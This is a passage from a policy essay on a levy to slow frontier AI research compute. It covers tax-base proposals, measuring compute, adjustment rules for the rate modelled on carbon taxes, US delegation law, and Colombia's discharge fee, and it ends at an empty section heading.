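*Data Taxation* offers an explicit formula. Sammet and Wale wrote the proposal for a hackathon, a short competition to develop ideas, and asked readers to point out its faults, so it is an early design. The tax on taking a model from an initial state to a final one is

tax = Φ(final) − Φ(initial),

where

Φ = max[f₁(P) × f₂(D) × γ − cap, 0].

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and D is the amount of training data in bytes. The functions f₁ and f₂ could give extra weight to large models, but the proposal uses P and D themselves. The adjustable rate γ depends on the type of data. The "cap" is an exemption for small models, not a limit. Subtracting the initial fee means that a developer who trains an existing model further pays only for the addition, and that training a model in many small steps doesn't avoid the tax.

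In the worked example, the exemption is zero and the target is a tax of $1 billion on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. This requires a γ of $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶. At the same rate, the tax on a skin cancer detection model with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents. The formula therefore charges general models heavily and narrow ones almost nothing, as Sammet and Wale intended.

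The tax depends heavily on how one counts the data. The example uses the figures for OpenAI's GPT-3, but Faivre and Cen put that model's training data at about 240 billion unique tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, this is about one terabyte, and the tax would be 21 million dollars instead of a billion. The larger figure probably includes all the text collected, not only the text kept for training. A developer would naturally report the smaller one.

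The proposal is also less different from a tax on training FLOP than its name suggests. Its formula multiplies parameters by data, and by a common rule of thumb, the computation in a training run is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The proposal therefore has the same main weakness as a FLOP tax, which is that most experiments would be taxed little or not at all.

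One reader of the proposal argues that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than later companies that match it, and suggests taxing only models that are large relative to the current leading model. This would focus the tax on frontier models, but someone would have to keep deciding which model that was. Another reader raises the problem that developers could train parts of a large model separately and combine them afterwards. Sammet and Wale doubt that this would work for the most capable systems.

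### A progressive tax below a cap

felipecalerof's design comes closest to a levy on frontier research. Each company would have a yearly limit on its research compute. Below the limit it would pay a tax whose rate rises as its use approaches the limit, and small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap would apply to single training runs. Companies could earn a higher research limit with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress.

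The post gives no rates, but suppose each unit of compute costs one dollar before tax. A company's first 20 units are untaxed, the next 40 are taxed at 50 per cent, and the next 40 at 150 per cent. No company may use more than 100 units.

| Research compute used | Tax | Average rate | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | $0 | 0% | $1.50 |
| 40 units | $10 | 25% | $1.50 |
| 80 units | $50 | 62.5% | $2.50 |

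A company that uses 80 units would owe 50 dollars, but if it split into two companies using 40 units each, they would owe only 20 dollars in total. This gives the authority another reason to count related companies as one.

A progressive rate gives up part of the saving described by the least-cost theorem, because companies pay different prices for their last unit. In the table, the largest company stops when another unit is worth less than $2.50 to it, while the middle one stops at $1.50. Moving a unit from the middle company to the largest would add about a dollar of value without changing the total number of units. The government should accept this loss only if it believes the largest company's research is more dangerous. That may well be true at the frontier, but a uniform rate above a high exemption would be simpler and closer to the method of Baumol and Oates.

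The larger difference is in the roles of the tax and the cap. In felipecalerof's design, the cap limits total research and the tax discourages less valuable uses of compute within that limit. Such a tax weakens over time, as felipecalerof acknowledges, because companies will pay more for compute as their methods improve. Under the standards-and-charges approach, the authority would respond by raising the rate. The levy would then be the main means of limiting research, and a cap would take over only if the levy failed.

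felipecalerof also notes that company limits restrain the leaders while followers catch up. A progressive tax has the same effect. Slower leaders would still delay the most capable models, but more companies would end up near the frontier, which could make misuse harder to prevent.

### What legislators have proposed

American legislators have mostly proposed other tax bases. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported progressive plans ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on data centres' energy. By October, Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) had listed ten kinds of tax on data centres, ten on AI companies and products, three on data, two on chips, and nine on automation or business and wealth in general. The list, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes taxes that governments could adopt as well as ones already proposed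 or enacted. None of its headings mentions training or research compute, which is understandable because Ramzanali's aims include raising revenue, protecting communities near data centres and discouraging layoffs, but not slowing frontier research.

The main proposals in Congress concern data centres. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), Senator Wyden's draft tax on their gross receipts has no rate yet, but it would be higher for data centres used by the largest cloud companies. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Moreno would tax away the value of any state or local incentive a data centre receives. Wyden will become chairman of the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027, but Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) suggests that Congress may more easily pass the parts of his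 draft that remove existing tax breaks.

A tax on revenue would be a poor way to slow frontier research. A start-up that rents compute makes a taxable payment to the data centre. A large developer that trains a model in its own data centre sells nothing, so its research would go untaxed unless the law put a price on its use of its own compute. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on purchased compute have the same loophole and would encourage large companies to build their own data centres.

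Taxes have an advantage because Congress can pass major fiscal bills with a simple majority through the budget reconciliation procedure. A cap on research compute is a regulation, so it would probably need the larger majority required to overcome a filibuster. A government might therefore enact the levy in felipecalerof's design without either cap.

### Reading the meter

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to track training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. According to the Act's preamble, the count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as the main training run. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold, so frontier companies need to calculate this figure anyway.

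A levy would need a quarterly total for each company, but the European duty applies model by model and may leave out experiments that never lead to a released model. Still, the Act gives an authority a legal definition to build on and makes it harder for companies to argue that nobody can count FLOP.

A bill in Congress could provide a useful check. It would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 chips. OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million, so it would need nearly 50 sites to keep each one below the threshold. If the reports included electricity use, an authority could calculate the most computing each site could have done, but it would still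 have to find out how much of that was research.

*Data Taxation* suggests using the logs that chip servers already keep. Companies would have to store a short record of who ran which model and how much data passed through it, and disabling the log would count as serious tax evasion. These logs, together with the figures developers already collect for their own planning, could support a quarterly tax return. Each company would report its total compute, split into research, service to outside customers and other uses.

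The law could count all compute as research unless the company proved otherwise. A developer with 100 units of compute that declared 40 as research and could document only 45 as serving customers would pay the levy on 55. This would remove much of the gain from vague or missing records. Free services would need special treatment, because there are no bills to check, and auditors would have to look closely at sales between related companies.

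This system would be affordable if it covered only a few large developers. Albrecht asks whether a compute tax would have to include video games, laptops and phones that correct spelling. A high exemption for each company's total research compute would exclude most of these, although companies just below the limit would have a reason to stay there.

### Revenue against restraint

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that greatly reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They add that the base of a compute tax also shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

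How strongly the two aims conflict depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which the use of compute falls when its price rises by 1 per cent. For every 100 dollars that companies would spend without a levy, and with an elasticity that stays constant as the price rises, the revenue would be:

| Levy | Use left, elasticity 1 | Revenue | Use left, elasticity 2 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
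| 50% | 67% | $33 | 44% | $22 |
| 100% | 50% | $50 | 25% | $25 |
| 300% | 25% | $75 | 6% | $19 |

If the elasticity is 1, revenue keeps rising with the levy, even when the levy cuts use by three quarters, but if the elasticity is 2, revenue peaks at a levy of 100 per cent and then falls, as Gordon and Patel expect.

The table also compares use with and without a levy at one moment, but the target in the earlier illustrations lets research compute grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the value of the tax base would rise by about two thirds in a year even if the price of compute fell by a third. Efficiency gains would shrink the base only if developers responded by using less compute, and so far they have used more.

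Under a target, officials set the levy to keep research compute on its planned path, so this aim takes priority over raising revenue. But the government must not come to depend on the money. If it had promised the proceeds to displaced workers, it would be reluctant to lower the levy after developers had slowed down, and it might prefer a looser target that left more compute to tax.

Funding the regulator is a safer use of the revenue because it takes so little money. A levy that raised 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would bring in about 100 million dollars, more than the annual funding IFP wants for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A levy meant to slow research doesn't have to repair the federal budget, which Gordon and Patel rightly say a narrow AI tax won't do.

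### Moving abroad

Ostertag argues that a compute tax would merely send investment elsewhere, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as alternative locations for data centres. Adjusting the rate doesn't answer this objection and could make the problem worse.

Suppose a developer does 100 units of research at home and moves 40 of them abroad. If the target covers only domestic compute, officials see a fall of 40 per cent and lower the levy, although the developer does as much research as before. If the target covers the developer's research worldwide but the levy applies only at home, officials see no fall and raise the rate, which gives the developer a reason to move more research abroad.

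Both the target and the levy should therefore cover all the research a company controls, wherever the chips are, so that moving a data centre would save no tax. Electricity and property taxes are harder to design this way because they depend on the site. A developer could still move its headquarters, and foreign competitors would pay nothing unless the government made the levy a condition of selling in its market. Auditing foreign data centres would also require cooperation from the companies or their host governments.

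The United States may be willing to use taxes against relocation. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will be penalized* reports that President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He gave no details, and he wants more data centres at home, not slower research. But a country that could collect such a tax could probably also collect a levy on its companies' overseas research.

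*AI Cap-and-Trade* explains that governments running carbon markets often give companies free emission permits so that they do not leave for countries with laxer rules. A levy could include a similar tax-free allowance. At a rate of 50 per cent, a developer using 80 units at $1 each would normally owe $40. With a fixed allowance of 60 units it would owe only $10, but each additional unit would still cost $1.50 including the levy. The company would therefore have less to gain from leaving but the same reason to economise. The allowance must not rise with current use, because that would cancel the charge on growth.

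### Dearer applications

Albrecht's main objection to taxing AI compute is that governments should generally avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods, a result from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Drug companies, weather services and banks all use AI compute, so taxing it would raise costs throughout the economy. Albrecht quotes Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", and Restrepo shares the objection.

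This is a strong objection to a tax on chips, electricity or tokens, but a weaker one to a levy on research compute, which leaves existing services untaxed. Such a levy might lower the prices of those services for a time, if developers moved chips from research to serving customers. But developers could try to recover the tax by charging customers more, especially where they had few competitors.

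Only the levy's narrow base protects existing services. A broad levy would make weather forecasts more expensive even if officials adjusted it perfectly to keep research compute on its target path.

Albrecht even suggests that the right tax on compute might be negative, that is, a subsidy. Companies that buy chips may help make later chips cheaper, and people who develop AI may enable inventions for which they are never paid. He admits that nobody knows how to design such a subsidy, and he is sceptical of arguments that justify a policy by unmeasured side effects. His scepticism applies equally to the case for a levy. If the benefits to others from frontier research exceed the harm, slowing it is a mistake even with an ideal tax base, and adjusting the rate would not reveal the mistake.

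## Setting the first rate and the rule for changing it

In the earlier illustration, research compute would grow 5-fold a year without a levy, and the government wants it to grow 2.5-fold. The levy rate needed to achieve this depends on how much less compute developers use when it costs more.

### A model of the levy

A simple model links the levy to the amount of compute:

C = A × (1 + t)^(−e).

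C is the compute developers use, and A is the compute they would use without a levy. A grows 5-fold a year. The levy t is a fraction of the untaxed price, so a levy of 100 per cent (t = 1) doubles the price. The exponent e is the price elasticity.

If e is 1 and the government introduces a levy of 100 per cent and leaves it there, compute halves. But A keeps growing 5-fold a year, and C grows just as fast because it is always half of A. Developers reach each level of compute about five months later than they would without the levy (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years), and this delay never lengthens. If e is 0.5, the same levy cuts compute by only 29 per cent and the delay is about two and a half months.

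A fixed levy therefore delays progress only once, so a government that wants slower growth has to keep raising it. To hold growth to 2.5-fold a year, the levy must cut compute to half of A after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. This requires 1 + t to rise by a factor of 2^(1/e) every year.

| Levy needed | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 9% | 19% | 41% |
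| After one year | 41% | 100% | 300% |
| After two years | 100% | 300% | 1,500% |
| After three years | 183% | 700% | 6,300% |

The levies for e = 1 are less harsh than they look, because the untaxed price of a FLOP falls by about a third each year. Doubling 1 + t every year therefore raises the price developers pay by only about 34 per cent a year.

The last column is hard to believe. After three years, developers would use an eighth of the compute they would have used without a levy, at 64 times the untaxed price, so they would spend eight times as much. They would probably run out of money first. Once a developer's budget is fixed, doubling the price halves what it can buy, which is an elasticity of 1. An elasticity of 0.5 can last only while developers can keep increasing their budgets, but in this industry that could be long enough to matter.

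### Estimating the elasticity

The three elasticities in the table are assumptions, each with a plausible reason behind it. A developer with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1. A developer that fears losing a race may raise more money to keep its research going, which would lower the elasticity. A levy that covers only research may increase the elasticity, because a developer can avoid the levy by moving chips from research to serving customers.

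Ordinary market data can give a misleading estimate of the elasticity of demand for compute, because demand also affects the price. In 2026 the rental price of AI chips rose while the leading developers were buying far more compute, probably because their growing demand pushed the price up. An elasticity calculated from those two facts would wrongly imply that developers want more compute when it costs more. To measure the elasticity, economists need a price change that wasn't caused by demand, and the levy itself would provide one.

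Climate economists have far more data than anyone setting an AI levy, but they still cannot predict precisely how much a given carbon tax will cut emissions. In *Mechanisms to Reduce Emissions Uncertainty under a Carbon Tax*, Hafstead and Williams (2018) modelled American emissions to 2050 under a tax that starts at 44 dollars a tonne and rises 5 per cent a year. Their confidence interval for total emissions runs 24 per cent either side of the expected figure, and uncertainty about the response to the price adds more to that range than uncertainty about economic growth or technology. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* reports that eleven economic models, all given the same tax as each other, projected reductions of between 13 and 35 per cent over a decade.

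The first quarter of a compute levy would narrow the range of elasticity estimates only a little. Suppose officials charge 19 per cent and research compute grows by 26 per cent in the quarter, exactly as planned. If compute would have grown 5-fold a year without the levy, the elasticity is 1. But officials cannot observe that growth rate, and the elasticity is about 0.7 if the rate was 4-fold and about 1.3 if it was 6-fold.

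A larger first step would narrow the range of estimates for the elasticity. With a levy of 100 per cent from the first day, the same uncertainty about untaxed growth would leave a range of only about 0.9 to 1.1. But if the elasticity is 1, research compute would also fall by a quarter within three months, far more than the target requires.

### The first rate

It makes more sense to start at 19 per cent, the rate for an elasticity of 1, because a wrong guess does little harm in one quarter. Compute ends the quarter 9 per cent above its path if the elasticity is 0.5, and 16 per cent below if it is 2.

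Officials should collect at least two quarters of compute reports before they start charging the levy. They could use these reports to estimate how fast compute grows untaxed, which they need to know to interpret the response to the levy. But if the path starts from the amounts reported in those quarters, developers have a reason to report as much research as they can. The legislature could avoid this by basing the starting point on records from before it announced the plan.

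Developers also need notice, and a published schedule would give them more information than the general warning that Baumol and Oates suggested. But if they know too far ahead that the levy will double next year, they may run experiments early to avoid the increase. Officials can do little about this except avoid large jumps, because most of the increase is needed to meet the target.

### The adjustment rule

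After the first quarter, officials compare the measured compute with the target and change the levy according to a rule:

increase in ln(1 + t) = k × ln(C / target).

The second logarithm is the log gap, which is zero when compute is on target, positive above it and negative below. The constant k sets how strongly officials respond to the gap. If compute is 20 per cent above the target and k is 0.5, the price including the levy rises by about 9.5 per cent, so a levy of 100 per cent becomes 119 per cent.

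Suppose first that the baseline is stable, meaning that untaxed compute grows no faster than the target. Raising ln(1 + t) by k times the gap lowers ln C by ke times the gap, so

next gap = (1 − ke) × this gap.

If ke is 0.5, each review closes half the gap, and if it is 1, the first review closes all of it. If ke is between 1 and 2, officials overshoot by less at each review, so compute swings from one side of the target to the other but still settles. If ke is above 2, the swings grow. The smoke tax based on current damage failed to settle in the same way, although officials can choose k here and had no such control over how damage responded to that tax.

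Firms may not respond at once. If they react one period late, officials raise the levy a second time before they have seen the effect of the first increase, and

next gap = this gap − ke × previous gap.

Now ke must be below 1, or compute never settles. The table shows five cases, all starting with compute at twice the target. In the last case, the baseline doubles relative to the target every period.

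| Period | Prompt response, ke = 0.5 | Prompt response, ke = 1.5 | Late response, ke = 0.5 | Late response, ke = 1.5 | Growing baseline, prompt response, ke = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 3.36 | 3.91 |

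(Compute as a multiple of the target.)

A value of 1.5 is tolerable when firms respond promptly. If they respond one period late, compute falls to a quarter of the target and then rises to more than three times the target.

Longer delays make this worse, and frequent reviews do not help. If officials review the levy every quarter but developers take an extra year to respond, ke must stay below about 0.35. Some responses would take only weeks, such as moving chips from experiments to customers, but others would be slow because a developer is unlikely to abandon a half-finished data centre. It is therefore sensible to start with a low value of k.

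### When the baseline keeps growing

The last column of the table is the realistic case, since untaxed compute grows 5-fold a year and the target only 2.5-fold. With yearly reviews, the baseline adds ln 2 to the gap between one review and the next, while the rule removes ke times the gap. The gap stops changing when the two are equal:

lasting gap = ln 2 / (ke).

If k = 1 and e = 0.5, the lasting gap is 2 × ln 2, so compute stays at four times the target. It grows at the intended 2.5-fold a year, so an official who looked only at growth rates would see no problem. But developers would be about a year and a half ahead of the target path, which is most of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain.

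The gap lasts because the rule raises the levy only when compute is above the target, and the levy has to rise every year to keep compute growing at the target rate. Quarterly reviews narrow the gap if developers respond within the quarter, because the baseline then adds only a quarter of ln 2 between reviews. With the same k and e, compute stays about 41 per cent above the target instead of 300 per cent.

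A better solution is to add a scheduled increase:

increase in ln(1 + t) = ln 2 / e + k × ln(C / target).

The first term offsets the growth of the baseline, and the second corrects only for surprises, so compute returns to its path as though the baseline were stable. With quarterly reviews, the first term is a quarter as large. If e is 1, it raises the price including the levy by 19 per cent each quarter.

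The scheduled increase depends on the elasticity, which officials do not know. Suppose they assume an elasticity of 1, review the levy quarterly and set k at 0.4. This value of k keeps the system stable for elasticities up to 2.5, even if developers respond a quarter late. But compute settles 54 per cent above the path if the true elasticity is 0.5, and about 20 per cent below it if the true elasticity is 2.

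Officials can deal with this without estimating the elasticity. If compute stays above the path for several quarters, they raise the scheduled increase itself, and if it stays below, they lower it. They need to do this gradually, because a schedule that changes faster than the ordinary correction can cause swings. An increase meant for a temporary gap keeps pushing the levy up after the gap has closed.

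### Adjustment rules for carbon taxes

Economists have proposed several rules of this kind for carbon taxes, mainly to reassure environmental groups that do not trust a tax to deliver a particular cut in emissions. Gilbert Metcalf of Tufts University suggested the first in 2009. Under his rule, the tax normally grows 4 per cent a year above inflation, but if total emissions since the start exceed a benchmark, it grows 10 per cent a year until they are back within it. Metcalf's *An Emissions Assurance Mechanism* (2018) changed the rates to 5 and 10 per cent and added a pause when emissions fall well below the target path, which reaches a 45 per cent cut from 2005 levels by 2035.

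Metcalf's rule changes the schedule of the tax rather than its level, which is the right way to correct a persistent gap. But his growth rates are far too low for compute. If a levy of 100 per cent rose by 10 per cent a year, it would be 110 per cent after one year, and the price including the levy would be 5 per cent higher. With an elasticity of 1, compute would still grow almost 4.8-fold.

Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams (2017), in *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism*, describe a continuous rule that is closer to the one above:

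percentage change in the tax = α × percentage gap from the target,

with increases limited to 100 per cent. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two values where a limit requires the smaller.) In their example α is 10, so emissions 3 per cent above the target raise the tax by 30 per cent.

Raising the levy by a percentage of itself works for a small tax but could be dangerous for a large levy. A 30 per cent rise takes a levy of 10 per cent to 13 per cent and increases the price including the levy by less than 3 per cent. The same rise takes a levy of 300 per cent to 390 per cent and increases the price by more than 22 per cent. With an elasticity of 1 and a stable baseline, compute would then go from 3 per cent above the target to 16 per cent below it. If the rule also applied to undershooting, which Hafstead and colleagues mention as an option, the next review would cut the levy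 by more than 100 per cent and turn it into a subsidy. The example was only meant to illustrate a carbon tax, but it shows why a rule for compute should change the whole price, 1 + t, and not the levy alone.

Public officials may prefer a simpler rule. Murray, Pizer and Reichert (2017), in *Increasing Emissions Certainty under a Carbon Tax*, describe a tax with a high path and a low path, both written into law in advance. It starts on the low path and moves to the high one if emissions are too high. They argue for a few large changes where each change has a fixed cost, because companies have to bring in accountants and engineers whenever the expected path of the tax moves. A schedule for a compute levy would avoid much of this cost even with quarterly changes, since developers could plan for the expected increase and only the correction would surprise them.

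Murray and colleagues also mention a tax rate that rises with total national emissions. This would be easy to explain, but it fails when the baseline grows quickly. If the price including the levy depended only on how far compute was above the target, the levy could keep rising only if compute kept moving further above the target. With ke = 1, compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

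Two other choices differ between carbon and compute. The first is whether to compare the target with this year's quantity or with the total since the start. Most carbon proposals use the total, because carbon dioxide stays in the air and because the weather and the business cycle affect any single year. The choice matters less for compute, because at 2.5-fold annual growth the latest year makes up about 60 per cent of the total. The second is how far ahead to set the path. Hafstead and colleagues recommend at least ten to fifteen years for carbon so that companies can plan power stations. At 2.5-fold annual growth, compute would increase almost a million-fold in fifteen years, and nobody can sensibly plan for that. A path of three or four years would be long enough to build a data centre and would leave room for a revision every two years.

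### What the simulations found

Resources for the Future used a model by Hafstead and Williams to test the adjustment in the MARKET CHOICE Act, a carbon tax bill from 2018. The bill would raise the tax by an extra 2 dollars every two years if total emissions were above its goals. In the simulations, this adjustment increased the chance of meeting the bill's target from 54 to 72 per cent and added about 1 dollar to the cost of each tonne of reduction. Average emissions fell by only 1 per cent, because the extra tax applied mainly in simulations where emissions would otherwise have been high. Even the worst outcomes improved little, as the level that emissions exceeded in only one simulation in forty fell by about 3 per cent.

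Small, frequent changes usually reached a goal more cheaply than large, rare ones, and reviews every two years did better than reviews every five. Results were less consistent on whether to change the tax's level or its growth rate. Hafstead and Williams found in their preliminary 2018 results that changing the level seemed better, while the later brief found that changing the growth rate reduced uncertainty more effectively. For compute, the argument about lasting gaps is a better guide than either result, and it supports changing both the level and the growth rate.

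Another result was that letting the tax fall when emissions were below the path lowered the average cost but could reduce the chance of meeting the target. A levy that can fall is still better, though a government that saw its compute path as a strict maximum might want one that only rises. Measurement errors would push a rise-only levy up even when developers were on the path. If the measured total were alternately 10 per cent too high and 10 per cent too low, a rise-only rule with k = 0.4 would at first add about 8 per cent a year to the price. Metcalf's pause does not solve this, because it cancels none of the earlier increases. A levy that can fall could perhaps also have a narrow band around the path in which officials make no correction.

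A carbon tax's initial price path mattered more than the adjustment, and this is the most important result for a compute levy. Resources for the Future concludes that an adjustment is unlikely to close the gap if the original tax was much too low for the target. Its *Adding Environmental Certainty to a Carbon Tax*, in which Metcalf explains his proposal, says that his faster increase would probably never be needed, based on consistent results from economic models. Carbon tax adjustment rules are therefore a backup for a tax that is already roughly right, while a compute levy might depend on its rule from the first year.

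*Using Taxes to Meet an Emission Target* (Harris and Pizer, 2020) compares tax rules across 10,000 simulated futures by attaching a penalty to each tonne emitted, about 34 dollars below the target and 143 dollars above it. The best policy mimicked a permit market with a minimum and a maximum price. Simple adjustable taxes achieved between 37 and 96 per cent of that policy's advantage over a tax with no adjustment.

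Among the simple rules, those that allowed large jumps in the tax were generally better if the higher penalty reflected real additional harm from emissions above the target, while gradual changes were better if it only reflected a political promise. The same reasoning suggests that officials should allow large increases in a compute levy if they believe the target marks a real danger, and smaller ones if it is just a reasonable pace that the legislature agreed on.

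In the forecasts by Harris and Pizer, untaxed American emissions over 31 years add up to about 2.3 times the target, whereas in the illustration here, untaxed compute is twice the target after a single year. So although the simulations support the general principle of adjusting a tax, their percentages are almost no guide to how well a levy would keep compute on its target path.

Harris and Pizer also point out a disadvantage of any tax. Traders in a permit market think about future scarcity, so the price responds as soon as their expectations change. Officials who run a tax see only what has already happened, and have to change the rate, wait, and change it again. An AI authority could look ahead a little by examining chip orders and data centres under construction. But it would then rely partly on developers' plans, and developers would have an incentive to describe them in whatever way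 lowered the levy.

### Rules and discretion

Someone has to have the legal power to change the rate. If Congress keeps that power, it must pass a law for every change, and research compute could grow 5-fold while it debated one.

The economist Joseph Aldy proposed a faster procedure for carbon in *Designing and Updating a US Carbon Tax in an Uncertain World* (2017). As Hafstead and colleagues describe it, the President would recommend a change and Congress would accept or reject it without amendment. Resources for the Future adds that the reviews would be regular and that a filibuster could not block the vote. Economists have called this structured discretion, because officials can use their judgement, but only at set times and in a set way.

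Structured discretion would suit revising a compute path every two years, when officials have to weigh disputed evidence about efficiency and capability. It would be too slow for quarterly rate changes, and each vote would give developers another chance to lobby.

Congress could instead write the formula into the law, so that the rate would change automatically and officials would only have to measure compute. American law already adjusts tax brackets for inflation automatically, and Hafstead and colleagues mention a tax credit for hybrid cars that depended on how many the manufacturer had already sold. A formula gives developers more certainty than a vote, but it cannot allow for events that its drafters did not foresee.

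A formula also doesn't prevent Congress from changing its mind. Murray and colleagues cite a 1997 formula meant to limit Medicare spending by cutting payments to doctors. Congress repeatedly delayed the cuts and repealed the formula in 2015. A levy that rose from 100 to 300 per cent in a year would face at least as much pressure. Making the increases automatic helps, because opponents would have to get Congress to act to stop them, but those opponents would be powerful companies with a lot of money at stake.

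### Delegating a tax rate to an agency

The remaining option is to let an agency set the rate. In 2017 Hafstead and colleagues doubted that this was possible in the United States. They cited the legal scholars James Hines and Kyle Logue, who thought the Supreme Court would probably allow Congress to delegate the power to set a tax but noted that nobody had tested the question directly. Judging by history, Congress also seemed unwilling to give that power away.

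In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court removed much of the constitutional doubt. Telecommunications companies pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for low-income people, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets the percentage every quarter, and Congress never set a maximum. The challengers argued that a law raising revenue must contain a numerical limit. The Court disagreed by six votes to three and applied its usual test, which requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The majority found one in the instruction to collect what is sufficient for the services the law describes.

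A compute levy would resemble this scheme in that an agency would reset a percentage every quarter to achieve a result chosen by Congress. A growth path of 2.5-fold a year is a more precise instruction than "sufficient". But the cost of the subsidies limits how much the FCC can collect, and nothing similar limits a levy meant to discourage research. If developers barely responded, the agency could keep raising the rate to thousands of per cent and still be following its instructions. A court might see that as a much larger grant of power, and the three dissenting judges would probably object to any tax without a rate or ceiling set by Congress.

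Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorise him to impose tariffs. A President who wanted a compute levy therefore could not safely rely on a general power to regulate AI or foreign trade.

The safest law would state the growth path, the formula, and ranges for k and the scheduled increase, and leave the agency to measure compute and choose values within those ranges. It would also set a maximum levy, which would answer most of the constitutional objection but might prevent the levy from meeting its target. With a maximum of 1,000 per cent, the levy could hold compute growth to 2.5-fold a year for about three and a half years if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, the levy would reach the maximum in under 21 months.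 Compute would then grow 5-fold a year again unless some other limit applied.

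## How adjustable charges have worked in practice

Three governments and one cryptocurrency network have used charges that change when a measured quantity misses its target. Colombia charges for waste discharged into rivers, Switzerland for carbon dioxide from heating, Singapore for driving on busy roads, and Ethereum for space in its shared record of transactions. The Colombian fee is the closest to Baumol and Oates's 1971 proposal, because its designers took their method from it.

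### Colombia's discharge fee

*Colombia's discharge fee program* (Blackman 2009) examines the fee's first five years, from 1997 to 2002. Each regional environmental authority set five-year targets for discharges of suspended solids and oxygen-depleting organic waste into the rivers in its area. Local government, industry and environmental groups had seats on the boards that chose the targets. Under the 1997 decree (available in the legal database FAOLEX), a target applied to the total discharged by present and future sources over six months, so a new factory reduced the amount that existing ones could discharge within the target.

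Dischargers paid for each kilogram:

fee = national minimum × regional factor.

In April 1997 the minimum fee was 39.50 pesos for organic waste and 16.90 pesos for solids. These minimums rose roughly with inflation, to 69.39 and 29.68 pesos in 2002. The regional factor started at 1 and rose by 0.5 for every six months in which a river missed its target. Blackman describes multiplication by 1.5 in his main text but addition of 0.5 in his appendix, and his graph of the rates fits the addition. After eight misses the fee would be five times the minimum. Because the factor rose by a fixed amount, the percentage increases shrank from 50 per cent for the first miss to 11 per cent for the eighth.

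The authorities chose very different targets. One aimed to cut organic waste by about 3 per cent in five years, another by 80 per cent. Some variation made sense because rivers and costs differ, but critics suspected that polluters had too much influence on the boards, since environmental groups were weak or absent in many regions.

Billing and collection were poor. Only one authority sent bills in 1997, and 24 did in 2002. The average authority billed 48 per cent of its dischargers, but the authorities that listed the most dischargers billed very few of them, so only about one discharger in eight overall received a bill. Authorities collected 27 per cent of the money they billed over the whole period. The authority around Bucaramanga collected 95 per cent, while three others collected 1 per cent.

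Municipal sewerage companies caused the most trouble. Households produced over three quarters of the organic waste that reached rivers through pipes, and in 1999 only 16 per cent of municipalities had a working treatment plant. Without a plant, a company could not reduce its discharges much, whatever the fee. Its waste kept pollution in the river above the target, so the fee rose for everyone on that river, including factories that had already cut their waste. Some companies also ran up debts for unpaid fees, which made it harder to borrow for the treatment plants that would have lowered their bills. In Barranquilla, the environmental authority took control of the city's sewerage company until it agreed to pay 2.5 billion pesos.

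The sewerage companies paid about 40 per cent of what they owed, and Blackman's figures imply that everyone else paid only about 20 per cent. Factory owners still complained loudly that the sewerage companies did not pay, and some withheld their own payments in protest.

According to the environment ministry's own evaluation, organic waste fell by 27 per cent and solids by 45 per cent in five years under the nine authorities that ran the scheme properly. Elsewhere the reductions were much smaller, or pollution rose. In 2002, excluding one authority that exceeded its goal sevenfold, the average authority achieved only 13 per cent of its goal for organic waste that year. The dischargers reported all these figures themselves.

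Blackman doubts that the fee was the only cause where pollution fell. Before authorities could charge anyone, they had to find the dischargers, give them permits and measure their waste. This work also made it possible to enforce Colombia's existing legal limits on discharges, which many authorities had barely enforced. Authorities also had to report their results to the ministry twice a year, and most could keep the fees they collected. Blackman considers these incentives for officials at least as important as the incentive for polluters.

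The regional evidence supports his caution. In Barranquilla, organic waste fell by 47 per cent in two years, but the authority had not enforced the limits before, so better enforcement could explain the fall just as well as the fee. Around the Negro River, organic waste fell by 62 per cent in three years. The authority there had already enforced the limits, so this seems better evidence for the fee, but companies had signed agreements to adopt cleaner production just before the fee began.

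### Colombia's reforms and later results

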